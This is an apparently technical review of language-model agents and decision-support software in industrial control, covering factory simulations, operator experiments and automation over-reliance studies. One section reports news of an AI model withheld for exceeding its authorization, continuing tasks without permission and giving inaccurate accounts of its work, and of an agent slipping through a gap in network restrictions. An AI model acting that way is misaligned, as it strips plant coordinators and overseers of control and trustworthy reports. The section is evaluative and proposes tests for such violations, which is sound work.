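The language models' diagnoses were more accurate with the tool than without it, but less accurate than the tool's own. The models would have been right 92.8% of the time if they had chosen the correct diagnosis whenever either they or the tool had produced it. Their main error was sticking with their own diagnosis. They failed to adopt the tool's correct answer in 140 of 295 cases, but gave up a correct answer for the tool's wrong one in only 15 of 99. Kim deliberately chose a tool that made enough mistakes for the test to be informative, so the percentages don't represent the best available equipment. Developers should still compare the combined system with the tool alone, because comparing it only with the language model would have made this combination look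 like a success.

Dividing the work between several language models and ordinary software can improve accuracy. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check the instruction files for 3D printers before printing. One model extracts settings such as nozzle temperature from the file, and another extracts the recommended ranges from the manuals. Ordinary software calculates how far each setting falls outside its range. A third model predicts whether the part will be good or have one of four defects. On 200 files, the best version was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the best single model working directly from the file.

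Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test on 40 files, the version that later performed best made five mistakes, four of them by labelling good parts defective. Only eight parts were good, so it wrongly flagged half of them. Eight parts are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers included some good parts with unusual settings to make the test harder. But the 87.5% comes from a collection in which four out of five parts are defective. In a normal print shop, where most files are good, the same tendency would produce many more false alarms and a lower score.

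*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for maintenance work, with more than 140 questions based on industrial situations, a simulated sensor system and four specialised agents. The agents cover sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). Another agent coordinates them, either by calling on each as needed or by drawing up a full plan first. The benchmark tests whether this agent can gather information, such as when someone last cleaned a sensor, but not whether it can safely change a machine's settings.

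### Agents in charge of a simulated factory

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich let language models run a simulated production line. They modelled it on a real demonstration line that places up to five wooden blocks on a plate. Six modules surround a hexagonal conveyor: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules (one of which can rotate blocks), an inspection station, a recycling module that removes blocks from faulty products, and a delivery point.

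The researchers compared three ways of organising the agents. In the design they call "orchestrator", a central agent runs the conveyor and delegates work to one agent per module. The rest of this reference uses the word more broadly, for any of the three designs if the software also passes exceptions to a person. In the peer-to-peer design, the module agents send messages directly to each other. In the single-agent design, one agent controls everything. All three used the same openly available language model, Gemma4:31B, on a local workstation.

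Each design attempted nine challenges ten times. The table gives the share of runs in which the agents completed the order.

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five identical blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Five different blocks from one module | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Blocks from both modules, one rotated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4. As 3, but one block magazine is empty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
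| 5. As 3, but the first attempt contains a defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7. All blocks in the first assembly module are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8. The first assembly module signals success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9. A conveyor segment signals success but doesn't move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| **Mean solve rate** | **87%** | **93%** | **93%** |
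| Mean time | 279 seconds | 353 seconds | 163 seconds |
| Mean tokens used | 375,000 | 222,000 | 312,000 |

Suppliers charge for tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At the cloud prices Köhle and colleagues quote, a simple order would cost less than one US cent, and the worst failure about 26 cents.

Challenges 8 and 9 are silent faults, in which the equipment wrongly signals that it has done its job. Only the orchestrator design got round the dead conveyor segment every time, by sending plates in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute this to the central agent having a narrower job and a view of the whole conveyor. The single agent often got stuck retrying the blocked route, while the peer-to-peer agents had to pass the information to one another.

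When every block in the first assembly module was defective, the same central agent failed in eight of ten runs. It kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection and never tried the second module. The failed runs averaged 17.5 minutes and almost two million tokens before they timed out. The two successful runs each needed at least 258 commands, though an agent that already knew about the fault could have filled the order with 18. On a real line, such a loop would also waste material and machine time. A simple rule could stop it, such as calling the coordinator after three failed inspections of parts from the same module, but the researchers didn't test one.

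The overall ranking depends heavily on the choice of challenges. The orchestrator design completed 78 of 90 runs and the others each completed 84, but a few more conveyor faults among the challenges could have reversed the order. With ten runs per challenge, even ten successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 74%.

In all three designs, conventional software also gave the agents an up-to-date summary of the factory before each decision, including the position of every plate. Without this summary, the single agent's solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and on the conveyor fault it halved to 20%. The agent could no longer tell whether the equipment had failed or the agent itself had lost track of a plate. The simulated summary has no sensor noise, but in a real factory a dirty or broken sensor could put a false position into the summary.

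### Checking an action in simulation first

The framework in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* simulates each action the language model proposes before using it. After each failed check, the model gets an explanation of what went wrong and tries again. If no attempt passes, the framework falls back on a conservative policy or a human operator.

The first test used random maps of up to 25 plant states, with arrows showing which changes of state were allowed. The model had to find a path from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o found a valid path at the first attempt on 80% to 100% of maps, depending on their size, and on all of them after corrections. A small open model, Llama 3.2, succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps with five corrections. It often failed because it proposed a path that the checker had already rejected. The checking helped, although a standard search algorithm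 would solve any of these maps without a language model.

In the second test, the software had to keep two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5 missed the target by an average of 1.03 degrees, and a conventional controller by 0.76. The gap was wider in a simulation of the heaters, where the average errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees. The language model took an average of 34 seconds to choose each action on the real heaters and once took 73. The temperature kept changing in the meantime, so the model checked its plan against outdated readings. For the simulated trials, the researchers allowed a fixed 30 seconds for planning and paused the heaters while the model worked.

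These are old models, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. When a language model predicted the temperature itself, its prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, partly because it ignored heat losses. A checker still needs a numerical simulation, because a language model's own forecast can repeat the mistake in its plan.

The framework includes a hand-off to a human operator if the software runs out of attempts, but neither test included this step. Instead, the researchers used the software's last path on the maps and the best action it had found for the heaters. The tests therefore did not measure how well the hand-off works.

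Li and colleagues use a stricter check for machines that process long sheets of material. A new controller setting must keep every command within its limits, perform better than the current setting, and remain stable when the simulation's assumptions are somewhat wrong. On a laboratory-scale machine, their framework reduced tension errors by 55.7% and speed errors by 82.4%. The stability requirement guards against an imperfect model of the machine, but it might not catch a faulty sensor.

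Köhle and colleagues suggest using simulation even more cautiously. Agents would write and test a production program in the simulator, and an engineer would approve it before it ran on real equipment. This removes the time pressure, but the agents would no longer handle unexpected faults during production.

### Whether agents keep to their authority

None of these tests measured whether an agent tries to exceed its permissions. In the simulated factory, conventional software removed physically impossible actions from each agent's list of options, so the agents could not attempt them. The score was the share of orders completed, which rewards persistence. Only challenge 4 gave an agent credit for stopping and asking a person for help, in that case to refill a magazine.

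Recent news about a general-purpose model suggests that it is worth testing whether an AI process manager stays within its authorization. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

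This was not a factory test, and OpenAI did not say in its statement how often the model overstepped. An orchestrator with a short list of permitted commands also has far fewer ways to exceed its authority than an agent with internet access. But Jain described a trade-off that applies to factories too. Developers want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and the same persistence can lead it to exceed its limits. On the moulding line, an orchestrator that can't lower the holding pressure by 9% might look for another permitted setting with a similar effect. Inaccurate accounts of its own work would also be a problem, because a coordinator relies on the list of actions already taken.

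Limits outside the model reduce this risk only if they have no gaps. Digital Trends also reports that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, after which OpenAI stopped the training run. A plant could test both the agent and its limits by simulating faults that only a forbidden action would fix. It would then count how often the agent calls the coordinator, tries a blocked command or gets around the limits. A hundred runs without a violation would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

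### What simulated tests leave out

The people who build a test know the faults in advance. Kim gave the language models descriptions of the candidate faults, and Eslaminia and colleagues allowed five possible answers. A real plant can have a fault that nobody listed, or two faults at once whose symptoms partly cancel out. A high score on known faults is weak evidence that the software could handle either case.

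Simulators also leave out much of what makes a plant difficult to run. The heater experiment gives a rough idea of the effect: a conventional controller's average error was 3.6 times as large on the real heaters as in the simulation. The researchers had moved to the simulation because room conditions and varying starting temperatures made the physical trials hard to repeat. A factory has the same kinds of variation, along with worn parts, late deliveries and people who open guards or change settings by hand.

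The main limitation of these tests is that nobody has to take over from the software. In the fourth factory challenge, an agent asks for a refill and waits for an operator to confirm it, but the operator doesn't have to diagnose anything. When the agents got stuck in the seventh challenge, the run timed out. On a working line, a coordinator would arrive after 17 minutes of failed attempts, find half-built products in the modules and a log full of repeated commands, and have to work out that the first module's blocks were defective. Only tests with people can show how long that takes and whether the software's explanation helps or misleads the coordinator.

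## Experiments on operators with AI support during plant faults

Researchers can test whether AI support helps operators by giving it to one group, withholding it from another and causing the same faults for both. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87.

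The AI gave advice and the operator took every action, so the experiment tested decision support rather than limited autonomy. But the participants' task was much like a coordinator's after a hand-off, because they had to respond to a fault after the software had offered an explanation.

### Four groups and three faults

The researchers split the recruits into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more tool than the group before.

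| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the same colour | Paper | No | 22 |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No | 23 |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No | 21 |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes | 21 |

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment's design. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant to the fault. In groups 2 to 4, yellow, orange and red marked low-, medium- and high-priority alarms. The printed procedures were in a booklet with a table of contents. For the on-screen procedures, an operator clicked on an alarm to see the steps for dealing with it.

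Each participant faced three faults, in separate sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Pressure control:** the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply:** the tank's main nitrogen source fails. The operator switches to a backup that starts slowly, and turns down the pump so that the pressure falls less quickly in the meantime.
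- **Reactor cooling:** a fault in the heat recovery section threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off an alarm flood. Nobody can repair it from the control room. The operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when the researchers assume that a field worker has fixed the problem.

### What the AI told the operator

A panel on the screen named the likely cause of the fault, warned of its possible consequences and listed recovery steps. The list was a shortened version of the standard procedure, adapted to the current state of the plant. A box on the panel blinked when the advice changed. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the panel could also identify a fault before the first alarm.

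In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) explain that the software combined a probability model, based on the plant's physical equations, with a program trained by trial and error. It was not a language model. The probability model looked for readings that rarely occur together. Suppose automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 3% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 2.85% of the time. If they normally coincide only 0.5% of the time, seeing both at once is suspicious, and the software checks whether a known fault would explain it. This resembles the SPE chart, which also reacts when measurements depart from their usual relationship to each other.

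The probability model then predicted the tank pressure several steps ahead and recommended the action with the best expected outcome. The trained program suggested an exact setting, such as a nitrogen flow. The panel showed that setting to the operator only if it fell within the probability model's recommended range. Otherwise it showed only the range.

For the reactor fault, the researchers found it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller model for that fault alone. Any weakness in the AI's results on this fault could therefore come from the software as well as from the difficulty of the task.

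### Effects of each added tool

Amazu and colleagues compared each group with the one before it. The table gives the differences with a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the added tool had no effect. The paper prints the smallest p-values as 0, which means they are below 0.0005 and round to zero at three decimal places.

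| Fault | Adding alarm priorities | Adding on-screen procedures | Adding AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | More alarms acknowledged (0.015), fewer alarms (0.033) | Faster final adjustment (0.029) | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened (all below 0.0005), fewer alarms silenced (0.010) and acknowledged (0.026) |
| Nitrogen supply | None | Fewer slow recoveries but also fewer very fast ones (0.045) | Faster reaction, recovery and switch to the backup (all below 0.0005), less serious consequences (0.004), fewer alarms (0.008) |
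| Reactor cooling | Fewer errors (0.034), reactor kept under control for longer (0.002), more alarms silenced (0.004) and acknowledged (0.007) | Fewer alarms acknowledged (0.005) | More alarms acknowledged (0.018) |

The table leaves out accuracy because the results are hard to interpret. The researchers calculate accuracy as a squared error, so a higher number is worse, but they don't make clear whether a group with "higher accuracy" had a higher number or was more accurate. The table also leaves out the AI group's better overall performance ratings in the two tank faults, because those ratings are recovery times sorted into three bands and add nothing to the finding of faster recovery.

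People dealt with both tank faults faster with AI support. Part of the improvement probably came from earlier warning, because time was measured from the start of the fault and the AI could point to the fault before any alarm sounded. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the earlier warning and how much from a diagnosis or a shorter procedure, and a plant might get some of it from a more sensitive alarm.

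Operators responded faster with AI but did not make significantly fewer errors. For the tank faults, an error meant that the plant shut down or that the pressure was not recovering by the end of the session. The p-value for the AI's effect on errors was 1 for both faults. Almost everyone handled the pressure-control fault successfully with or without AI, so there was little room for improvement. In the nitrogen fault, however, the consequences were less serious with AI. The scale of consequences includes air leaking into the tank, which can form a flammable mixture. A quick recovery can therefore prevent some harm even if a slower operator would also have recovered eventually.

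In the reactor fault, the AI's effect on errors was also not significant (p = 0.176). The only significant change was that people acknowledged more alarms, which may not be an improvement. Amazu and colleagues treat frequent acknowledgement as good alarm management when they discuss alarm priorities, but elsewhere they treat it as a possible sign that the operator has not spotted the critical alarm.

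The paper's summary of the AI results is more favourable than its detailed tables. According to the summary, recovery was faster with the AI in all three faults, but the researchers did not measure recovery time in the reactor fault. A summary table also marks the AI group's "response time" in that fault as significantly lower, but the detailed table gives p = 0.06. For the reactor, response time means how long the operator kept the temperature under control, so a lower value would be worse.

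The AI may still have helped in an alarm flood even though the experiment found no effect on errors. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. If 36% of people succeed without AI, nearly 80% would have to succeed with it for the experiment to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Alarm priorities gave the more encouraging result in the alarm flood. People whose alarms were coloured by priority made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer. The number of alarms did not differ significantly (p = 0.584), so the colours probably helped people choose which alarms to deal with first. This would be a reason to rank exceptions on the moulding line by urgency when several arrive together, whatever explanation the orchestrator attaches to each.

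Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference. The study contradicts itself about one borderline result in the pressure-control fault (p = 0.058), first reporting more alarms with on-screen procedures and then fewer.

### Allowing for 96 comparisons

The three detailed tables contain 96 significance tests, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If none of the tools had any effect, about five tests would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance. There were 25, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain some.

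A simple, strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. Eight results pass, all for AI support in the two tank faults, including faster reaction and recovery in both. The reduction in errors with alarm priorities does not pass. This correction can be too severe when outcomes are closely related, as they are here, so that reduction is worth testing again but is not a firm finding.

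Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the reactor fault, the two models gave conflicting estimates of the AI's effect.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 (adds priorities) | Group 3 (adds on-screen procedures) | Group 4 (adds AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

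The models may disagree because they treat the groups differently. The logistic regression has a single coefficient for "group", which implies that it treats the labels 1 to 4 as steps on a scale. With everything else equal, its estimates must then move in the same direction at every step, so it would be poorly suited to showing that one tool helped and the next one hurt. The Bayesian network can treat the groups as separate categories. Its estimates fit the finding on alarm priorities better, but they are based on little more than 20 people per group.

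### Workload and situation awareness

Several other papers use data from the same experiment, so they add measurements but don't independently confirm its results. Abbas and colleagues compared the conditions of groups 3 and 4. They report 47 participants in total, but their group sizes add up to 48. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41 people with and without the AI.

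People with AI support rated their workload lower on average. They also scored lower on situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing and is likely to do next. Abbas and colleagues measured awareness through self-ratings and questions about monitoring, planning and intervention. They write in their abstract that awareness rose, but report in their results and discussion that it fell. They give no significance tests for the workload and awareness averages.

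Mietkiewicz and colleagues also reported a trade-off in 2024, and suggested that operators' awareness may fall as they come to depend on the software. Alternatively, operators who already had a diagnosis may have had less reason to explore the plant. Either effect would matter to a coordinator who later has to manage without the software's advice.

Eye tracking gives some support to both explanations. During the pressure-control fault, people with AI looked mainly at the suggestions and the controls, and less at the procedures. But individuals varied a lot. Some followed the AI alone, some used only the standard procedures, and others checked one against the other. Abbas and colleagues found that people who kept closer to the suggested settings tended to have higher awareness scores. People who understood the plant well may have found the advice easier to follow, so this doesn't show that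 following it made them more aware.

Pupil size is the best physical evidence of lower workload, since pupils tend to widen with mental effort. In a 2025 analysis, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that pupils were 5% to 9% smaller with AI support (p = 0.003), after adjusting for each person's pupil size before the first critical alarm. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

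The pupil result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The analysis treats 91 measurements from at most 41 people as independent. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group spent more time looking at a different part of the screen, so brightness could have affected the result. Lower workload is still a reasonable interpretation because the questionnaires also indicated it, although they came from the same experiment.

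Operators' opinions of a tool can also differ from its effect on their speed. In 2024, Amazu and colleagues reported that the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly more helpful, on average, than the other groups rated theirs. The AI group, however, was the fastest in the tank faults.

### Predicting when an operator will fail

The researchers also tested whether software could predict from control-room logs that an operator was about to fail. If it could, a plant might use adaptive allocation to bring in help or offer to automate part of the recovery.

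The Bayesian network by Amazu and colleagues classified 89.5% of outcomes correctly, compared with about 72% for always predicting success. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, but alarms also increase because an operator is failing, so a high count may come too late for anyone to prevent the failure. Reaction time had no predictive value, which is a reason not to judge support software by speed alone.

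Abbas and colleagues applied a different model to the logs and reported that it reached 95.8% accuracy in the reactor fault and predicted some failures well in advance. They suggest that the software could then offer to take over a control action if the operator confirms. They did not test whether such an offer would help, and it would give an overloaded operator one more request to answer.

### What short sessions with students can show

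This kind of experiment can provide evidence of cause and effect if the groups are alike to begin with, because everyone faces the same faults with different tools. Amazu and colleagues report an equal split but do not mention random assignment, so differences in skill between the groups could explain some of the smaller effects. Such differences are less likely to explain the large gains in speed with AI.

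The tools build on each other, so the experiment measures the effect of adding AI to coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. A plant with neither might see a larger or smaller benefit. The researchers also did not directly compare the AI group with group 2, which had the highest success rate in the alarm flood, as estimated by the Bayesian network.

Students may react differently from professionals. An experienced operator might recognise a nitrogen failure at once and gain little from a diagnosis, or might use the advice better by noticing when it doesn't fit. An older nuclear plant experiment also tested students, and it adds separate evidence that support can help beginners. As Abbas and colleagues summarise it, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students software for identifying the right procedure during abnormal events, and errors and decision time both fell by 25%.

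*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic test in a replica of a power-grid control room. The researchers sought people with substantial experience of judging what would happen if part of the grid failed. Because of pandemic restrictions, they studied one operator at a time instead of a full team, so even this test does not show how colleagues check each other's decisions.

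In the formaldehyde plant experiment, each tank fault began 60 seconds into a session of at most 18 minutes, and participants knew they were there to deal with faults. A coordinator may wait hours for an exception while doing other work, so a reaction time from the experiment could be far too short for the "noticing" term in the time test.

The researchers also treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and scored participants partly on how closely they followed those settings. The experiment therefore didn't test how operators respond to wrong suggestions, such as those the orchestrator on the moulding line might make when the pressure sensor is dirty.

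## Experiments on over-reliance when the software is wrong

Over-reliance can lead a coordinator to act on a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or to miss a fault because the software raised no alarm (an omission error).

On the moulding line, a coordinator who read "overpacking" and lowered the holding pressure without weighing a housing would make a commission error if the real cause was a dirty sensor. If a chip in the mould starts to leave a rough edge on every housing, the pressure curve barely changes, so the orchestrator raises no exception. A coordinator who then doesn't look at a housing for the rest of the shift makes an omission error. Nothing prompts the coordinator to check for the missed defect, whereas a wrong recommendation at least gives them something to check.

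### Why people stop checking

Most explanations of over-reliance start with attention. A coordinator with other work to do looks less at the process the software is monitoring. Trust also leads coordinators to look less, because after months of correct diagnoses they expect the next one to be correct too. Time pressure may contribute, since a coordinator may not have the minutes that a check takes.

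Skipping a check can also be a sensible use of time. If the orchestrator's diagnosis is wrong in one exception out of 100 and a check takes two minutes, the coordinator spends 200 minutes checking for each error found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the error would be. Coordinators learn from experience how often the software is wrong, but they learn little about the consequences of a rare mistake that hasn't happened yet.

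Trust doesn't necessarily follow the software's performance either. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which the software's reliability changed from block to block and participants received immediate feedback on their results. Their trust depended on how reliable the software was at the start. Trust then declined in both groups instead of following the changes in reliability, although participants' performance did follow those changes.

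People can also trust software too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly when it isn't. A remedy for over-reliance that only makes coordinators more suspicious could therefore do harm.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that over-reliance impairs performance. Complacency here means monitoring automation too little. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

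For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation was constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures. This group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so over-reliance may depend on how predictable the automation is as well as how good its record is.

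When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This supports the explanation based on attention, and it is a concern for factories because coordinators usually have other work. The participants used a small simulation for a couple of hours, so the 20 minutes can't be taken as the time it takes a coordinator to become complacent.

### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses in process control

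A research group in Berlin studied both kinds of error with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system automatically controls oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions. An aid announces faults, diagnoses them and lists the steps to take. The operator can check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the clicks show what the operator looked at.

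In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on this system and analysed the results of 23. They warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten training faults correctly for one group but missed two of the ten for the other, and the experimenter made sure that group knew about the misses.

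The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid was right about the first nine, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. Participants also had two small side tasks, including recording a reading every minute.

| Error | Group that was only warned | Group that met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
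| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

A warning alone did little to prevent omission errors, but experiencing two faults that the aid missed during training helped a great deal. The trained group also checked more readings while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. By the second missed fault after training, the groups performed almost equally, probably because the others had learned from the first.

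This experience did not reduce commission errors. All participants had worked through two faults that the aid failed to announce before it gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters still accepted that diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look more often when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn how far to trust the aid's alarms separately from how far to trust its diagnoses.

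The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. Seventeen of 23 people accepting one wrong diagnosis is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 90%. The difference at the first missed fault corresponds to eight of 10 people against two of 11. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups are too small to estimate its size precisely.

Most of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the readings needed to test it. On the first nine faults, they had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for people who caught the error. But a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

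Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish two ways an operator can accept a wrong diagnosis after checking a reading that contradicts it. The operator may notice the contradiction but trust the aid over the reading, or may look at the reading without taking it in. Requiring coordinators to open the sensor history before accepting a diagnosis would not prevent either error.

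In their second experiment, failures of the aid also affected people more strongly than a run of correct work did. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long participants used the aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They also found that failures had strong effects. These results are encouraging for training, though a few hours in a laboratory can't reproduce a year of correct diagnoses.

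The evidence on time pressure is harder to interpret. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, one version of the aid carried out its plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Manzey and colleagues report that people using this version spent more time checking the diagnoses than people who had to carry out the steps themselves. The deadline may have focused their attention, or they may have had fewer other things to do. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the versions differed in both time pressure and what the operator did.

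### What happens as software takes on more

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three automated aids. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault, the next also recommended actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions once the operator agreed. All three improved performance and reduced workload while they worked. Students who had used the most automated aid had problems when they had to manage without it. Over-reliance on wrong diagnoses occurred with all three aids, so limiting the software to diagnosis did not prevent it.

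Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots using software that identified where ice was forming on an aircraft. The software helped the pilots when it was right, but when it was wrong they performed worse than with no aid. The harm was greater if the software also recommended a response.

A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in their reply to Kaber, combined 18 experiments of this kind. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when software does more of a function or takes over later functions, such as choosing and carrying out an action. The analysis used Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if performance worsens with every step.

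| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but made recovery harder after a breakdown. The evidence for the benefit is stronger. The significance tests were one-sided, so they looked only for effects in the expected direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, the benefit would still pass the 0.05 threshold, but the harm would narrowly miss it (p of about 0.06). The τ values show the direction of the effects but not their size, so a plant can't use them to estimate how many extra minutes a coordinator would need.

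The trade-off looked steepest where software moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Across six experiments that spanned this shift, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This result is often used to argue for leaving the choice of action to a person, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group.

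A breakdown in these experiments also meant that the automation stopped working and the person took over. An orchestrator that confidently attributes a problem to overpacking when the cause is a dirty sensor is still running, and the coordinator may not realise that they need to step in. The meta-analysis counted such errors under situation awareness, along with questionnaires and other measures, so its breakdown figure doesn't cover them.

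Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the criteria for choosing the studies were reasonable, but doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from such data. The meta-analysis gives a plant good reason to rehearse breakdowns before widening an orchestrator's authority, but it isn't precise enough for the plant to use it to set the limits of that authority.

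### When a reviewer increases the error rate

None of this means that a reviewer who rejects more advice is a better one. Suppose software makes yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a housing is defective, and a person reviews each one. Let e be the software's error rate, o the share of its errors that the reviewer overrules, and w the share of its correct judgements that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The final error rate is

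e(1 − o) + (1 − e)w.

If the software is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 judgements. A reviewer who overrules 60% of those errors corrects 30 and leaves 20. If the reviewer also overrules 5% of the 950 correct judgements, that adds 47.5 errors, for a total of 67.5, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. If the reviewer overrules only 2% of the correct judgements, that adds 19 errors, and the error rate falls from 5% to 3.9%.

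Review reduces errors only if w is less than eo/(1 − e), which is about 3.2% in this example. This condition is harder to meet as the software improves. If the software's error rate is 1%, a reviewer who still catches 60% of the errors must wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.6% of the correct judgements to reduce errors overall.

The formula counts all errors equally, though in practice some often matter more than others. It also assumes that overruling a wrong answer produces the right one. That is true of a yes-or-no question, but a coordinator who rightly rejects "overpacking" as the cause could still choose another wrong cause.

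### The Siemens inspection experiment

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that provides real values for these rates, conducted with workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. Of the 56 participants, the researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every product. The remaining 48 had worked for an average of almost 14 years.

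Each worker inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, for a total of 9,600 assessments. The photographs showed 172 good boards and 28 with defects such as a missing component. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, and used an interface modelled on the factory's own.

All participants saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could make mistakes, but not how often it did. A randomly chosen group also saw an anomaly map, which the researchers call a heatmap. The same software produced the map, and the map did not make the software's judgements more accurate.

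The study's main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct scores followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
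| Wrong scores overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Errors per 200 boards | about 13 | about 3 | 5 |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They didn't slow the workers down, since both groups took about five seconds per board.

The software made five errors on the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. Workers who saw only the score caught most of those errors, but they also overruled 6.5% of the 195 correct scores, which added almost 13 mistakes. By the formula above, their final error rate was about 6.7%, compared with 2.5% for the software alone.

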